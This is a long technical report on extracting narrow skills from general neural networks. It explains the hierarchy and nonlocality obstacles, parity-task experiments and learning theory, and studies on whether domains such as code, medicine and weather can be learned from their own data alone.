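# Extracting narrow skills from general neural networks: hierarchy, nonlocality and the making of specialised models

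## What a narrow model is, and the ways to make one

A narrow model is a neural network that is strong in one domain and lacks most other skills. A general model has learned from broad data and is competent in many domains. The most capable AI systems in almost every field today are general, including the ones that people use for a single purpose. For example, the same network that writes Python in a coding assistant can also recount the fall of the Roman Republic, suggest what a rash might be and give a recipe for lentil soup. A programmer needs none of this to finish a function, but a computer has to hold all of the network's learned numbers in memory to run the assistant, including those that store these other abilities.

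With current methods, it is hard to extract one skill, such as coding, from a general neural network and leave the rest behind. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) traces the difficulty to two properties of neural networks. Some skills can be learned only after simpler ones (hierarchy), and a trained skill tends to be spread over parts of the network that also serve other skills (nonlocality). Researchers had studied both before, but mostly separately and for other purposes. The three authors, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, want narrow models for efficiency and safety. A smaller network that kept a general system's coding knowledge without its irrelevant breadth would save resources, and a system with fewer skills may also have fewer dangerous ones and be easier to understand and verify. They released the paper in May 2025 and presented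 it later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

"Narrow" has a looser meaning elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey written for policymakers, defines narrow AI by its purpose, as a system designed for one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. By that definition, a general model that a company has adapted to radiology and sells only to hospitals might count as narrow. In this report, it does not count as narrow if it still has its other skills.

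### Keeping a skill and removing a skill

People who ask for a narrow model may want a small network that keeps a particular skill, such as writing Python as well as a large model does at a fraction of the cost. Or they may want to be sure that a skill is absent, for example that the model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent. Measuring a model on Python is enough to show that it has kept Python. Showing that it has lost chemistry requires testing it on chemistry, then testing it again after a serious attempt to bring the skill back, because a skill can disappear from a model's answers while most of what it depends on is still in the weights.

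Even a perfect score on Python therefore doesn't show whether a model can do chemistry, and making a model smaller doesn't guarantee that it loses the unwanted skills. Michaud and colleagues compared ways of making small models for handwritten digits and for Python code, but did not test any of those models outside the narrow data, which they list as a limitation. They did test for other skills in their toy networks. They cut away as much as they could while one skill stayed recoverable, and a little further training then often brought back part of another skill they had hoped to remove. The outcome varied with the network's random starting point, and in some runs the other skill was gone.

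The opposite confusion is also possible. Removing a model's knowledge of chemistry may leave it as large and as expensive as before, with its knowledge of Roman history intact. For someone who only wants to spend less, that leftover knowledge is harmless.

### Networks, components and training

A neural network is a large calculation whose result depends on its parameters, which are numbers learned in training. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one neuron influences another. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function and passes the result on. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. In a network for images, early layers may detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. Training produces these detectors without a programmer writing them.

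Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another, for example from a noun to the pronoun that stands for it. A feed-forward block, made of ordinary neurons, then processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, this block consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

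DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model openly released in 2026, has 43 layers and 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion (under 5 per cent) are active at a time, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026). Its residual pathway is 4,096 numbers wide and has four parallel streams, where an ordinary transformer has one. The word "expert" misleadingly suggests a specialist in some subject. The developers' technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes shared experts alongside those the router selects, and in the first several layers a fixed formula picks the experts from the token's identity alone, whether the text is about Rome or Python.

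A component is a part of the network that an engineer can remove as a unit, such as a neuron, an attention head, an expert or a single dimension of the residual stream. Removing a neuron means deleting the weights into and out of it. Removing a residual-stream dimension is a bigger operation, because it means deleting all the parameters, in every layer, that read from or write to that dimension.

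Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters that Michaud and colleagues cut down in their experiments, has a loss of about 1.3 on Python files, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of roughly 27 per cent for the right token. The training procedure computes the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. A skill here means the ability to do one kind of task, measured by loss or accuracy on data of that kind.

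Training from scratch starts with random parameters. General models are first pre-trained on a huge and varied body of data, which for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more than 32 trillion tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes runs of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Fine-tuning starts with the parameters of a trained model and trains them further on a smaller, chosen dataset. It costs far less, which is why many specialised products begin with someone else's general model.

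### Six routes

The most direct way to make a narrow model is to train a small network from scratch on data from one domain. This requires enough data, and a skill that the network can learn from those data alone. Because the weights then hold little that did not come from the data, this is the cleanest way to keep other knowledge and skills out of the model. Real data are rarely limited to one domain, though. Python files contain comments in English, and a program for a pharmacy contains some pharmacology.

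Developers who want a specialised model today mostly fine-tune a general one, as Michaud and colleagues observe. They need access to the general model and data from the domain, such as a large collection of radiological images. The resulting model may be excellent in its domain, but it is as large as the original. Unrelated knowledge, such as Roman history, may fade because fine-tuning does not reinforce it, but a loss computed on radiology data contains no term that would remove it.

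Distillation trains a student model to match the output probabilities of a teacher model. These carry more information than the correct token alone. If the teacher gives one token a probability of 60 per cent and another 30 per cent, the student learns that both were reasonable continuations. The developer needs a teacher that is already strong in the domain, and domain texts to run it on. A student that starts from random weights inherits none of the teacher's components, and what it learns depends on the training texts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word "distillation" more broadly, for any training in which a student imitates a teacher's outputs, and mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by state-of-the-art models. Such a student is usually a general model already, so it keeps whatever breadth it had.

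Pruning removes components from a trained network. The engineer estimates how much the loss on domain data would change without each component, deletes those that seem to matter least, and then usually has to repair the damage with further training on the domain, called recovery training. Pruning requires the weights of a general model and data for the wanted skill. It is convenient that it requires no data for unwanted skills, but this also means the estimates do not measure what else the remaining components do. Because the finished model is a piece of the original network, other skills that relied on that piece may partly survive.

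In unlearning, the developer changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen skill or body of knowledge. This requires a forget set, the data on which the model should become bad, and a retain set, the data on which it should stay good. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand what the model should lose and collect examples of it. The network normally stays the same size, so unlearning doesn't reduce the compute needed to run it. It may also leave traces of the skill from which further training could rebuild it. Michaud and colleagues also tried combining unlearning with pruning. They continued training a network on the wanted skill alone, with a penalty called group lasso that pushes whole groups of weights to zero. They aimed to remove the parts of the network that the wanted skill did not use and to gather what it did use into fewer neurons.

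The remaining route must begin before the general model exists. A developer can arrange the training so that a skill collects in known components, which are then easy to delete. Gradient routing, which Michaud and colleagues single out as highly relevant to their question, does this by letting chosen training data update only chosen parameters. The developer must control the original training and be able to sort the data by subject while it runs, and few people can do this with a large model. The result is a general model with a detachable part, and the developer must again test whether the skill is confined to that part.

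### Two obstacles

Hierarchy is mainly an obstacle to training on narrow data. A child who has never learned to multiply or subtract would probably not get far with long division by seeing only solved problems, however many she saw. Practising the simpler operations would help her more than seeing more divisions. Michaud and colleagues found a strong effect of this kind in a toy task about whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If a real domain is like that, teaching a skill requires data broader than the skill itself, and some general training has to come before a narrow model. However, they call their task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not have to learn from a broad corpus of text in the way language models do.

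Nonlocality makes it hard to create a narrow model by cutting parts out of a general one. Suppose a restaurant stops serving fish, but the same cooks make everything on the menu. Dismissing a cook who is good with fish also hurts the stews, and the remaining cooks can still fry a sole. Similarly, deleting a network's components to remove one skill can damage another, and keeping enough components for the wanted skill can preserve much of an unwanted one. Two skills that share components in this way are entangled.

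How much they share seems to be a matter of degree. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compared pairs of related models from the Qwen2.5 family, and marked the 1 per cent of internal channels whose activity differed most between the two models when they handled mathematics or science in each of eleven languages. The sets of channels overlapped little between languages, and more, but still incompletely, between mathematics and science within one language. This looks like partial separation, which gives some hope that a skill can be cut out. But a channel's activity can change a great deal without the channel being necessary for the task, and only removing it would show whether it is. Michaud and colleagues did run removal experiments, but the language model they used was more than two hundred times smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

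An open question about what general models are underlies both obstacles. Their breadth may come from many diverse mechanisms, each for its own kind of task. If so, Michaud and colleagues argue, it should be possible in principle to move the relevant mechanisms into a small network and get a competent specialist. But if the intelligence of these models is better understood as a single algorithm that they apply to everything, a narrow model as strong as a general one could be difficult to make by any of the six routes, because the general model would use the same algorithm for Python as for every other task.

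## Why some narrow skills cannot be learned from narrow data alone

Training a network from scratch on narrow data works only if those data are enough for it to learn the wanted skill. Michaud and colleagues built a toy task in which all 40 networks trained only on examples of one skill failed to learn it, while most networks also trained on examples of simpler skills succeeded. Because they designed the task, they know exactly which skills it contains and which of them build on others, whereas nobody knows this about Python or radiology.

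### A task made of parities

The parity of a set of bits is 0 if an even number of them are ones, and 1 if an odd number are. In the sparse parity problem, a network receives a string of random bits and has to give the parity of a few of them. The positions that count are the same in every example, but nothing in the input marks them, so the network has to find them from example strings and their correct answers. Typically its loss stays flat for a long time and then drops sharply.

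In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) combined many such problems into a single task, multitask sparse parity. Each input has one control bit for each subtask, followed by the task bits. Exactly one control bit is on in each example, and it determines which task bits count. If control bit 2 is on, for instance, the answer might be the parity of task bits 2 and 7. Their main experiment had 500 subtasks, some much more common than others, and each depended on three of the 100 task bits. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then fell suddenly, generally earlier for more common subtasks. Averaged over all 500 subtasks, the loss fell smoothly.

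The quantization model offers a possible explanation for why language models' average loss falls smoothly as they grow, although particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. In this model, a network learns many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. Suppose that the k-th most useful skill matters for a share of the data proportional to 1/k^(α+1), and that the network learns the skills in order of usefulness. After it has learned n skills, the loss that further learning could remove is proportional to 1/n^α. This is a power law, like the curves researchers find when they measure the loss of increasingly large language models.

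If skills are independent in this way, narrow data should be an advantage. In the experiment with 500 subtasks, α was 0.4, so the hundredth most common subtask made up about one sample in 1,800. A network trained only on this subtask would see it 1,800 times as often and, under the quantization model's assumptions, would lose nothing by never seeing the other 499. However, Michaud and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that skills might not be independent, and that it could make more sense to think of them as a hierarchy in which some depend on others.

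Compositional multitask sparse parity (CMSP), which Michaud and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds such a hierarchy. No two subtasks share a task bit, and several control bits can be on at once. The answer is the parity of all the task bits belonging to the subtasks whose control bits are on. Examples with one control bit on are called atomic, and those with several on are called composite.

Suppose there are three control bits, A, B and C, and nine task bits. A corresponds to task bits 1, 4 and 8, B to 2, 5 and 9, and C to 3, 6 and 7. If the task bits are 101100101, the right answers are as follows.

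| Control bits that are on | Positions that count | Values there | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 8 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| B | 2, 5, 9 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| C | 3, 6, 7 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 9 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | all nine | five ones, four zeros | 1 |

You can get the last answer by counting the ones in the whole string, or by working out A, B and C separately, which gives 0, 1 and 0, and then taking the parity of those results. A network that has learned the atomic subtasks can use the second method as a shortcut. But if a network is trained only on examples with all three control bits on, its data gives no sign that the nine bits fall into three groups.

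### The same skill with and without the simpler ones

In their main experiment, Michaud and colleagues used four control bits and 64 task bits, with four task bits assigned to each control bit. The composite task, in which all four control bits are on, requires computing the parity of 16 task bits, and the other 48 are irrelevant. The networks were small, with one or two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), usually of 128 neurons each.

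In one condition, the training data contained the four atomic subtasks and the composite task in equal parts. Of 40 networks with two hidden layers and different random starting points, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, typically within 200 million. In the other condition, the training data contained only the composite task, and none of 40 networks learned it within 2 billion samples.

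A shortage of composite examples probably does not explain why the networks in the second condition failed, even though they trained on smaller batches (a batch is the set of samples used for one adjustment of the parameters). Each batch of mixed data held 10,000 samples, of which 2,000 were composite, while each batch of composite data held 2,000 samples, all composite. If the 2 billion counts samples of every kind, a full run on mixed data included 400 million composite samples, while a full run on composite data included 2 billion and had five times as many training steps. A typical successful run on mixed data needed at most about 40 million composite samples, so the networks trained on the composite task alone failed with fifty times that number.

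None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it, while 27 of the 40 trained on the mixture did. That difference is far too large to be luck. The result doesn't prove that the task is impossible to learn on its own, since a run of 20 billion or 200 billion samples might succeed, but 0 out of 40 is close enough to impossible for a developer with a limited budget.

### Why sixteen bits at once are so hard

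There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, and about 4.9 × 10^14 ways to choose 16, roughly 770 million times as many. A network that has already learned to solve the four atomic subtasks can avoid the larger search, because it only needs to compute the parity of their four results.

These counts give only a rough idea of the difficulty, since a network doesn't try sets of positions one by one. It improves by small steps, which work when a slightly better solution gives a slightly lower loss. With parity, finding 15 of the 16 positions is no better than finding none. The missing bit is as likely to be a one as a zero, and changing it changes the answer, so a prediction based on the other 15 is right only half the time.

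The data contain plenty of information. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that each example of a parity is a linear equation modulo 2, so a standard method for solving such equations can find the relevant positions from a number of examples proportional to the number of bits. For 64 bits, a hundred examples would almost certainly be enough. The size of the network isn't the problem either. They show that a single hidden layer of 17 neurons can compute the parity of 16 bits exactly if its weights are set correctly.

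The training procedure fails on parities of many bits. A neuron with random weights is on for some inputs and off for others, and training changes its weights according to how closely this pattern matches the right answers. But flipping one relevant bit always flips the parity and only occasionally switches the neuron, so for a parity of many bits the matches and mismatches almost cancel. Shoshani and Shamir proved that the average squared correlation between such a neuron and a parity of k bits is below 6e^(−k/4), a limit that shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for every four bits added to the parity. When each training step includes random noise, as in the method they analyse, a gradient this small has hardly any effect and the weights wander at random.

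Earlier results of this kind showed only that, for any given training method, some parity must be hard to learn. Shoshani and Shamir proved that every parity of sufficiently many bits is hard for a standard network with one hidden layer, and that the number of training steps needed grows exponentially with the number of relevant bits. Their theorem explains the trend, but it does not predict the failures in the CMSP experiment. At 16 bits, its bound on the failure probability is above 1, which guarantees nothing, and it covers a different training method and loss. The experiment showed that 16 bits out of 64 were already too many for these networks.

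Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, proposed a measure, called the leap, of how much a good order of learning can help. It is roughly the largest number of new input variables that a network has to pick up at once if it learns the parts of a problem in the best order. They conjectured that for a problem with d inputs, of which only a few matter, learning time grows approximately as d^L, where L is the leap or 2, whichever is larger. They proved a version of this for some functions learned by two-layer networks.

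A 16-bit parity on its own has a leap of 16, because no smaller subset of its bits helps to predict the answer. Adding four 4-bit parities to the problem reduces the leap to 4, because the network can learn them one after another and the 16-bit parity then brings in no new bits. With 64 inputs, the number of inputs raised to the power of the leap falls from 64^16, or about 8 × 10^28, to 64^4, or about 17 million. CMSP has control bits and doesn't meet the conditions of the conjecture exactly, so these figures shouldn't be used to predict training time, but they do show how adding a few simpler tasks can make an infeasible problem feasible.

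### How the simpler tasks help

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the four atomic parities and the second combines them. A network with only one hidden layer has no second layer to combine them, so it should do worse. To test this, they trained two kinds of shallow network on the mixed data, including a wider one with about as many parameters as the deeper network.

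| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Parameters | Networks that learned the composite task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 25,602 | 27 of 40 |
| 1 | 128 | 9,090 | 19 of 40 |
| 1 | 361 | 25,633 | 16 of 40 |

A difference of eight runs in 40 could be partly luck, but the deeper networks also learned much faster, even compared with the wider shallow network. Depth therefore seems to help in itself, not just by adding parameters.

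But 19 of the 40 smaller shallow networks did learn the composite task. Michaud and colleagues note in a footnote that these networks learned slowly, but still faster than networks trained only on composite samples. Broad data must therefore have some benefit that doesn't come from combining the results of one layer in the next. They don't explain this benefit, but training on the atomic subtasks may help the network pick out the 16 of the 64 bits that matter. Shoshani and Shamir note that the training signal can be much larger for a neuron whose weights are equal on all the relevant bits and zero elsewhere. Atomic samples might move some neurons towards such weights, from which even a shallow network could make progress. Nobody has tested this in CMSP networks.

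The CMSP experiment also leaves open whether the atomic subtasks helped because they were parts of the composite task, or whether any easier tasks would have helped. A smaller experiment by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, bears on this question. They gave a network 32 bits and trained it to output three parities at once, those of bits 1 and 2, bits 3 and 4, and bits 1 to 4. The network began to learn the four-bit parity just after it had mastered the two pairs. When the researchers replaced the four-bit parity with that of bits 5 to 8, which is equally difficult on its own but unrelated to the pairs, the network learned it much later. The easier tasks therefore helped more when they were parts of the harder one, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the network must have used the pairs in some way to compute the four-bit parity.

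Their control is important because networks often learn skills in sequence even when the skills are unrelated. Liu and colleagues call this the domino effect. They trained a network on two independent parities, one of which appeared ten times as often as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rarer parity only after it had learned the common one. The rarer parity took about twice as long to learn, not the ten times as long that its weaker signal might suggest. They trace this to training methods such as Adam, which rescale the gradient before each step. While the common skill's gradient is large, it takes up most of every step. Once the network has learned that skill, its gradient shrinks and the next skill's gradient takes up more of each step.

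They summarise this competition in an equation. If u_i is the part of skill i that the network still has to learn and p_i is how often the skill appears in the data, then

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (Σ_j p_j u_j + N₀),

where η sets the speed of learning and N₀ stands for effort that benefits no skill. The sum in the denominator runs over all skills, so each skill slows the others down as long as it is unfinished. To represent dependence, Liu and colleagues multiply the right-hand side by a factor that should become large only when the skill's prerequisites are in place. In one simulation with three skills in a chain, the rarest came first and the most common came last, because each needed the one before it.

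A general model may learn a rare skill late because common skills compete with it or because it builds on them. A developer who wants a narrow model can leave the common skills out of the training data in the first case, and the model will learn the rare skill sooner, but in the second case it may then never learn it. Both causes produce the same staircase on a plot of training progress, so the developer cannot tell which is at work by watching a general model learn. They would have to remove the suspected prerequisite and train again, as Michaud and colleagues did.

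Some skills behave as if they were independent. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) derived equations for multitask sparse parity in which progress on each skill depends only on that skill's share of the data. After they fitted a single constant to a network learning one skill, the equations predicted quite well when a network would acquire each of five skills.

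The skills in these equations are independent because only one control bit is on at a time, so no two skills ever apply to the same input. The composite and atomic subtasks in CMSP don't share inputs either, since an example with all four control bits on is never an example of an atomic subtask. Yet the atomic subtasks greatly affect whether a network learns the composite one. The equations can't represent this effect because each skill in them is a ready-made function that only needs to grow stronger. A real network has to build the function first, and it can reuse parts that it built for something else. Two skills can therefore depend on each other even if they have no examples in common, so sorting data into topics may not reveal a skill's prerequisites.

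### Prerequisites or breadth

Parity is an extreme case, because most useful skills do give partial credit. A network that cannot work out what a Python function computes can still learn that a colon follows its argument list, that the next line is indented and that a variable name is likely to come up again. Learning each of these lowers the loss a little, so training can make progress from the start.

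In real text, several skills also seem to help predict the same token. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues examined how well language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that store the vocabulary) predicted individual tokens. For some tokens the loss fell suddenly at one model size, but more often it fell at several sizes, as it would if many skills each contributed to the prediction. They caution that this pattern could also mean that learning is gradual and that no separate skills exist.

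A narrow dataset also usually contains easy cases. A collection of Python files has one-line assignments as well as recursive functions, and a radiology archive has obvious fractures as well as faint ones. Training on such a collection is more like the mixed condition in the CMSP experiment than the composite-only condition, in which the experimenters left out every easy example. The obstacle should be most serious where a skill depends on simpler skills that rarely appear separately in its own data. For example, a set of finished mathematical proofs may omit the elementary algebra that readers can do in their heads.

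The broad data in this experiment consisted only of the four prerequisites and the composite task, with no unrelated parities. The result therefore supports teaching a network the prerequisites of a skill, but it gives no reason to think that training on everything is necessary. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the parities of unrelated pairs helped much less than those of the right pairs.

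A curriculum of prerequisites would probably be enough for CMSP. A developer could present the atomic subtasks first and the composite task afterwards. Michaud and colleagues did not try this, but their networks learned the atomic subtasks first even when all the samples were mixed together. But a curriculum requires a list of prerequisites, which the experimenter has written for a toy task but no one has for coding or diagnosis. Liu and colleagues describe working out which skills depend on which from the course of training as extremely challenging, and offer only the easier calculation from known dependencies to training curves.

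A developer who doesn't know a narrow skill's prerequisites can train on broad data, which are likely to include them. Broad data also contain a great deal that the narrow model will never need, so the developer has to do extra training and then remove the surplus from the model. Even a perfect curriculum wouldn't always make removal unnecessary, because a prerequisite may itself be a skill that the finished model should lack.

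Recent work suggests that prerequisites matter for language models too, but may not be enough. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small language models two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, so that 48213 becomes 82134. The other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, so that 82134 becomes 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations in a row, including at least one of each kind.

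Some versions of each model learned both operations separately, and others learned only the first. Qu also gave some versions up to 300 worked examples of combined problems. Qu then trained every version with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Only a completely correct solution counted as a success. The table shows the share of attempts at new combined problems that were correct after this training.

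| Model | First operation only, plus 300 combined examples | Both operations, no combined examples | Both operations, plus 300 combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17% | 0% | 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 23% | 48% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 40% | 0% | 87% |

The same 300 combined examples helped a model far more if it had already learned both operations. The difference was even larger with 100 combined examples. Models that had learned only the first operation stayed at 0 per cent, while those that had learned both reached between 31 and 98 per cent. This agrees with the CMSP result, and here the models learned the prerequisites first, as they would in a curriculum.

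But knowing both operations was not enough for a model to combine them. Before reinforcement learning, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 combined problems in 64 attempts at each. Afterwards, only Gemma solved any. From its training logs, this seems to be because it had occasionally solved a combined problem among those set aside for training (6 out of 2,000, with 64 attempts at each), which gave the procedure a few successes to reinforce. The other two had the same difficulty as the networks trained on a 16-bit parity alone, in that all their outputs earned the same reward.

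Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, built both requirements into a mathematical model of learning from text. In the model, a network acquires an advanced skill only after all its prerequisites, and it can combine two skills only if they are linked, directly or through other skills, by appearing together often enough in the training text. They did not check whether real text has this structure, but Qu's experiments are consistent with it. A curriculum for a narrow model would therefore need examples of the parts working together as well as examples of the parts themselves.

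One of Qu's results complicates the idea of a prerequisite. The models that had seen 300 combined examples, but had never practised the second operation by itself, used it correctly in some of their solutions. Yet before reinforcement learning, they almost always failed when asked to perform that operation alone. They had learned it only as a step in a longer procedure. All three were already general language models before the experiment, so they may have relied on other abilities that a small network with random weights would lack.

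## Deciding whether a real domain can be learned on its own

Before training a model, a developer can usually find out how much data a domain has, how far the task depends on language and general knowledge of the world, and whether the easier skills it builds on appear in the same data. Together, these give a fair idea of whether the domain's own data will be enough, even without a list of its prerequisites.

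### Domains that stand on their own, and domains that lean

Chess does well on all three. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, started with random weights and the rules of the game, and made its own data by playing about 44 million games against itself. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, it won 155 and lost 6. Nothing outside the board affects the game, and self-play starts with easy lessons because weak players make many simple mistakes that their opponents can exploit.

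Weather and protein research both have large stores of data that are not language. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, has only about 37 million parameters. It learned from 39 years of reconstructed global weather, and it was more accurate than the main system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. Meta's protein model ESM-2, whose largest version has 15 billion parameters, learned from tens of millions of protein sequences by filling in hidden amino acids. Its training data contained no text about biology, yet researchers could predict much of a protein's three-dimensional shape from the model's internal activity. Neither case compares the specialised model with a general one at equal compute, but knowledge of unrelated subjects such as Roman history seems unlikely to have improved GraphCast's forecasts.

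Driving is a less clear case, although Michaud and colleagues give it as an example of a domain that needs no broad corpus of text. Cameras and other sensors supply plenty of data, and most of a driver's work is steering and braking. But responding to a hand-written detour sign or a police officer waving cars through a red light requires knowledge that driving data rarely contain. Waymo built its research model EMMA (2024) on Google's general model Gemini partly to use such knowledge.

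Specialised models for theorem proving and computer security mostly start from general models. Michaud and colleagues cite DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Foundation-Sec-8B as typical. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. DeepSeek used its general model V3 to break hard theorems into smaller steps for the prover's training data, and the largest version of the prover also started from V3's weights. Finished formal proofs are scarce, and they leave out most of the informal reasoning that leads a mathematician to them. Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B by training Meta's Llama 3.1 further on about 5 billion tokens of security text. Understanding a report on a break-in requires knowing what a server, a bank and a payroll department are, and 5 billion tokens about security are unlikely to teach all of that.

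Medical text lies in between. According to the survey of earlier work in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026), BioBERT's developers continued training from a general model, while PubMedBERT's started from scratch with a vocabulary of medical tokens. PubMedBERT's developers argued that vocabulary was the main problem with continuing, since a general model may have to split a drug's name into fragments. In French, DrBERT started from scratch on 7 gigabytes of medical text, while CamemBERT-bio achieved competitive results by continuing from a general model on a smaller corpus, at a fraction of the cost. So medicine can be learned from medical text, at least well enough for the small models of those years, but starting from scratch was not clearly better. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) followed Qwen2.5 models as they trained on clinical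 text and found that the adapted models steadily closed in on general models of the next larger size. The larger adapted models closed more of the gap, though each unit of compute improved the largest models only about a tenth as much as the smallest.

### How much data is enough

The Chinchilla rule, a common guide for ordinary text, is that a given amount of compute is best used with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Code needs far more tokens per parameter. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on code alone, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, and used the results to predict the best ratio for a larger compute budget. They then used that larger budget in three ways.

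| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss on unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 20 | 0.2568 |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 150 | 0.2538 |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 424 | 0.2585 |

The middle row, the ratio they had predicted, has the lowest loss. They attribute the need for so much data to repetition. Much code repeats the same constructions, so a model has to process a great deal of it before it encounters a new kind of program.

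These ratios allow a rough check on any domain. At 20 tokens per parameter, Cisco's 5 billion tokens of security text would suit a model of about 250 million parameters, a thirtieth the size of Foundation-Sec-8B. A collection of 300 million tokens would suit one of only 15 million. The rule is a guide to the best use of compute and doesn't set a minimum amount of data, but a developer with only a thirtieth of the data it recommends should probably not plan to train from scratch.

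Repeating the data helps only up to a point. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), researchers at the data-curation company DatologyAI used collections of about 300 million tokens each in chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs. They pre-trained models of 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on one of the collections. When a model had been pre-trained only on general web text, its loss on unseen domain text began to rise after roughly five passes through the collection, a sign that it was memorising. Models overfitted less during fine-tuning when the collection had also been mixed into their pre-training data, even though a 5 per cent share meant they had already made 33 passes through it.

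Mixing the domain data in early lowered the final loss by 0.8 per cent in chemistry, 1.5 per cent in proofs and 2.0 per cent in music. On proofs, this was enough for the 1-billion-parameter model to overtook a 3-billion-parameter model that had seen proofs only in fine-tuning. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in results of this kind. The experiment tested when to add domain data, and because every model also trained on general text, it does not show whether domain data would suffice alone. The results do suggest that general text has a benefit unrelated to prerequisites, because it keeps a model from memorising a small collection. Early mixing also preserved more general knowledge through fine-tuning, which the researchers count as an advantage but which is a drawback for anyone who needs a model without other skills.

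### What text adds to code

Code is the best-studied borderline case. There is a lot of it, and it has strict rules of its own, but programmers write it to do things in the world and explain it in English.

Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of coding models that Alibaba released in 2024, seems to have been adapted from general models, although Michaud and colleagues name it as a notable exception to that practice. In *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe the models as derived from the general Qwen2.5 models and "continues pretrained" on 5.5 trillion tokens. Luo and colleagues also list Qwen2.5-Coder among the models whose training continued from a general one.

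The report is still useful for its experiment on data mixtures. Hui and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of code, text and mathematics, and tested each version on coding, mathematics and general knowledge. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

| Code : text : maths | Common coding tests | BigCodeBench (coding) | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (broad knowledge) | Average of all seven scores |
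|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 : 0 : 0 | 49.8 | 40.3 | 23.8 | 42.8 | 37.3 |
| 85 : 10 : 5 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 52.5 | 56.8 | 48.9 |
| 70 : 20 : 10 | 48.3 | 38.3 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 55.0 |

(The report prints an average of 31.3 for pure code, but the seven scores in that row average 37.3.)

Hui and colleagues chose the 70 : 20 : 10 mixture because it outperformed the others, and suggest that text and mathematics may help with coding once there is enough of them. Their table doesn't support that suggestion. The mixture had the best overall average, but pure code had the best score in both coding columns. The version with a little text and mathematics was the worst at coding. A steady effect of text wouldn't explain that pattern, so differences of a few points may be partly noise. If these runs also began from Qwen2.5's weights, even the "pure code" version had already been trained on general data.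 That would help explain its 42.8 per cent on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing earns 25. The experiment does support adding text if you want a coding model that can also do other things.

Luo and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in 2025 by repeating all 117 of their training runs with 30 per cent ordinary text in the mixture, and again with 70 per cent. Text helped small models that had little code to learn from. At 31.6 million parameters, both mixtures beat pure code when there were fewer than about 40 tokens of code per parameter, and the 30 per cent mixture stayed ahead up to almost 300. This advantage almost vanished at 173 million parameters, and at 0.94 billion pure code was better at every ratio.

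Luo and colleagues matched the runs by the amount of code and added the text on top, so the runs did not use equal compute. A model on the mixture with 30 per cent text trained on about 1.4 times as many tokens as its pure-code counterpart, and one on the mixture with 70 per cent text trained on about 3.3 times as many. The larger mixture models did worse than the pure-code ones despite this extra training, so matching the compute would only have made pure code look better. The result for small models is more doubtful, because 31.6 million parameters is well below the range that Luo and colleagues give for the models they trained, and the figure seems to come from extending a fitted curve. They also measured only the loss on unseen production code. This loss is averaged over many tokens, most of them easy, so it might hide a weakness on the rare tokens that depend on understanding what a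 hospital or a tax office needs.

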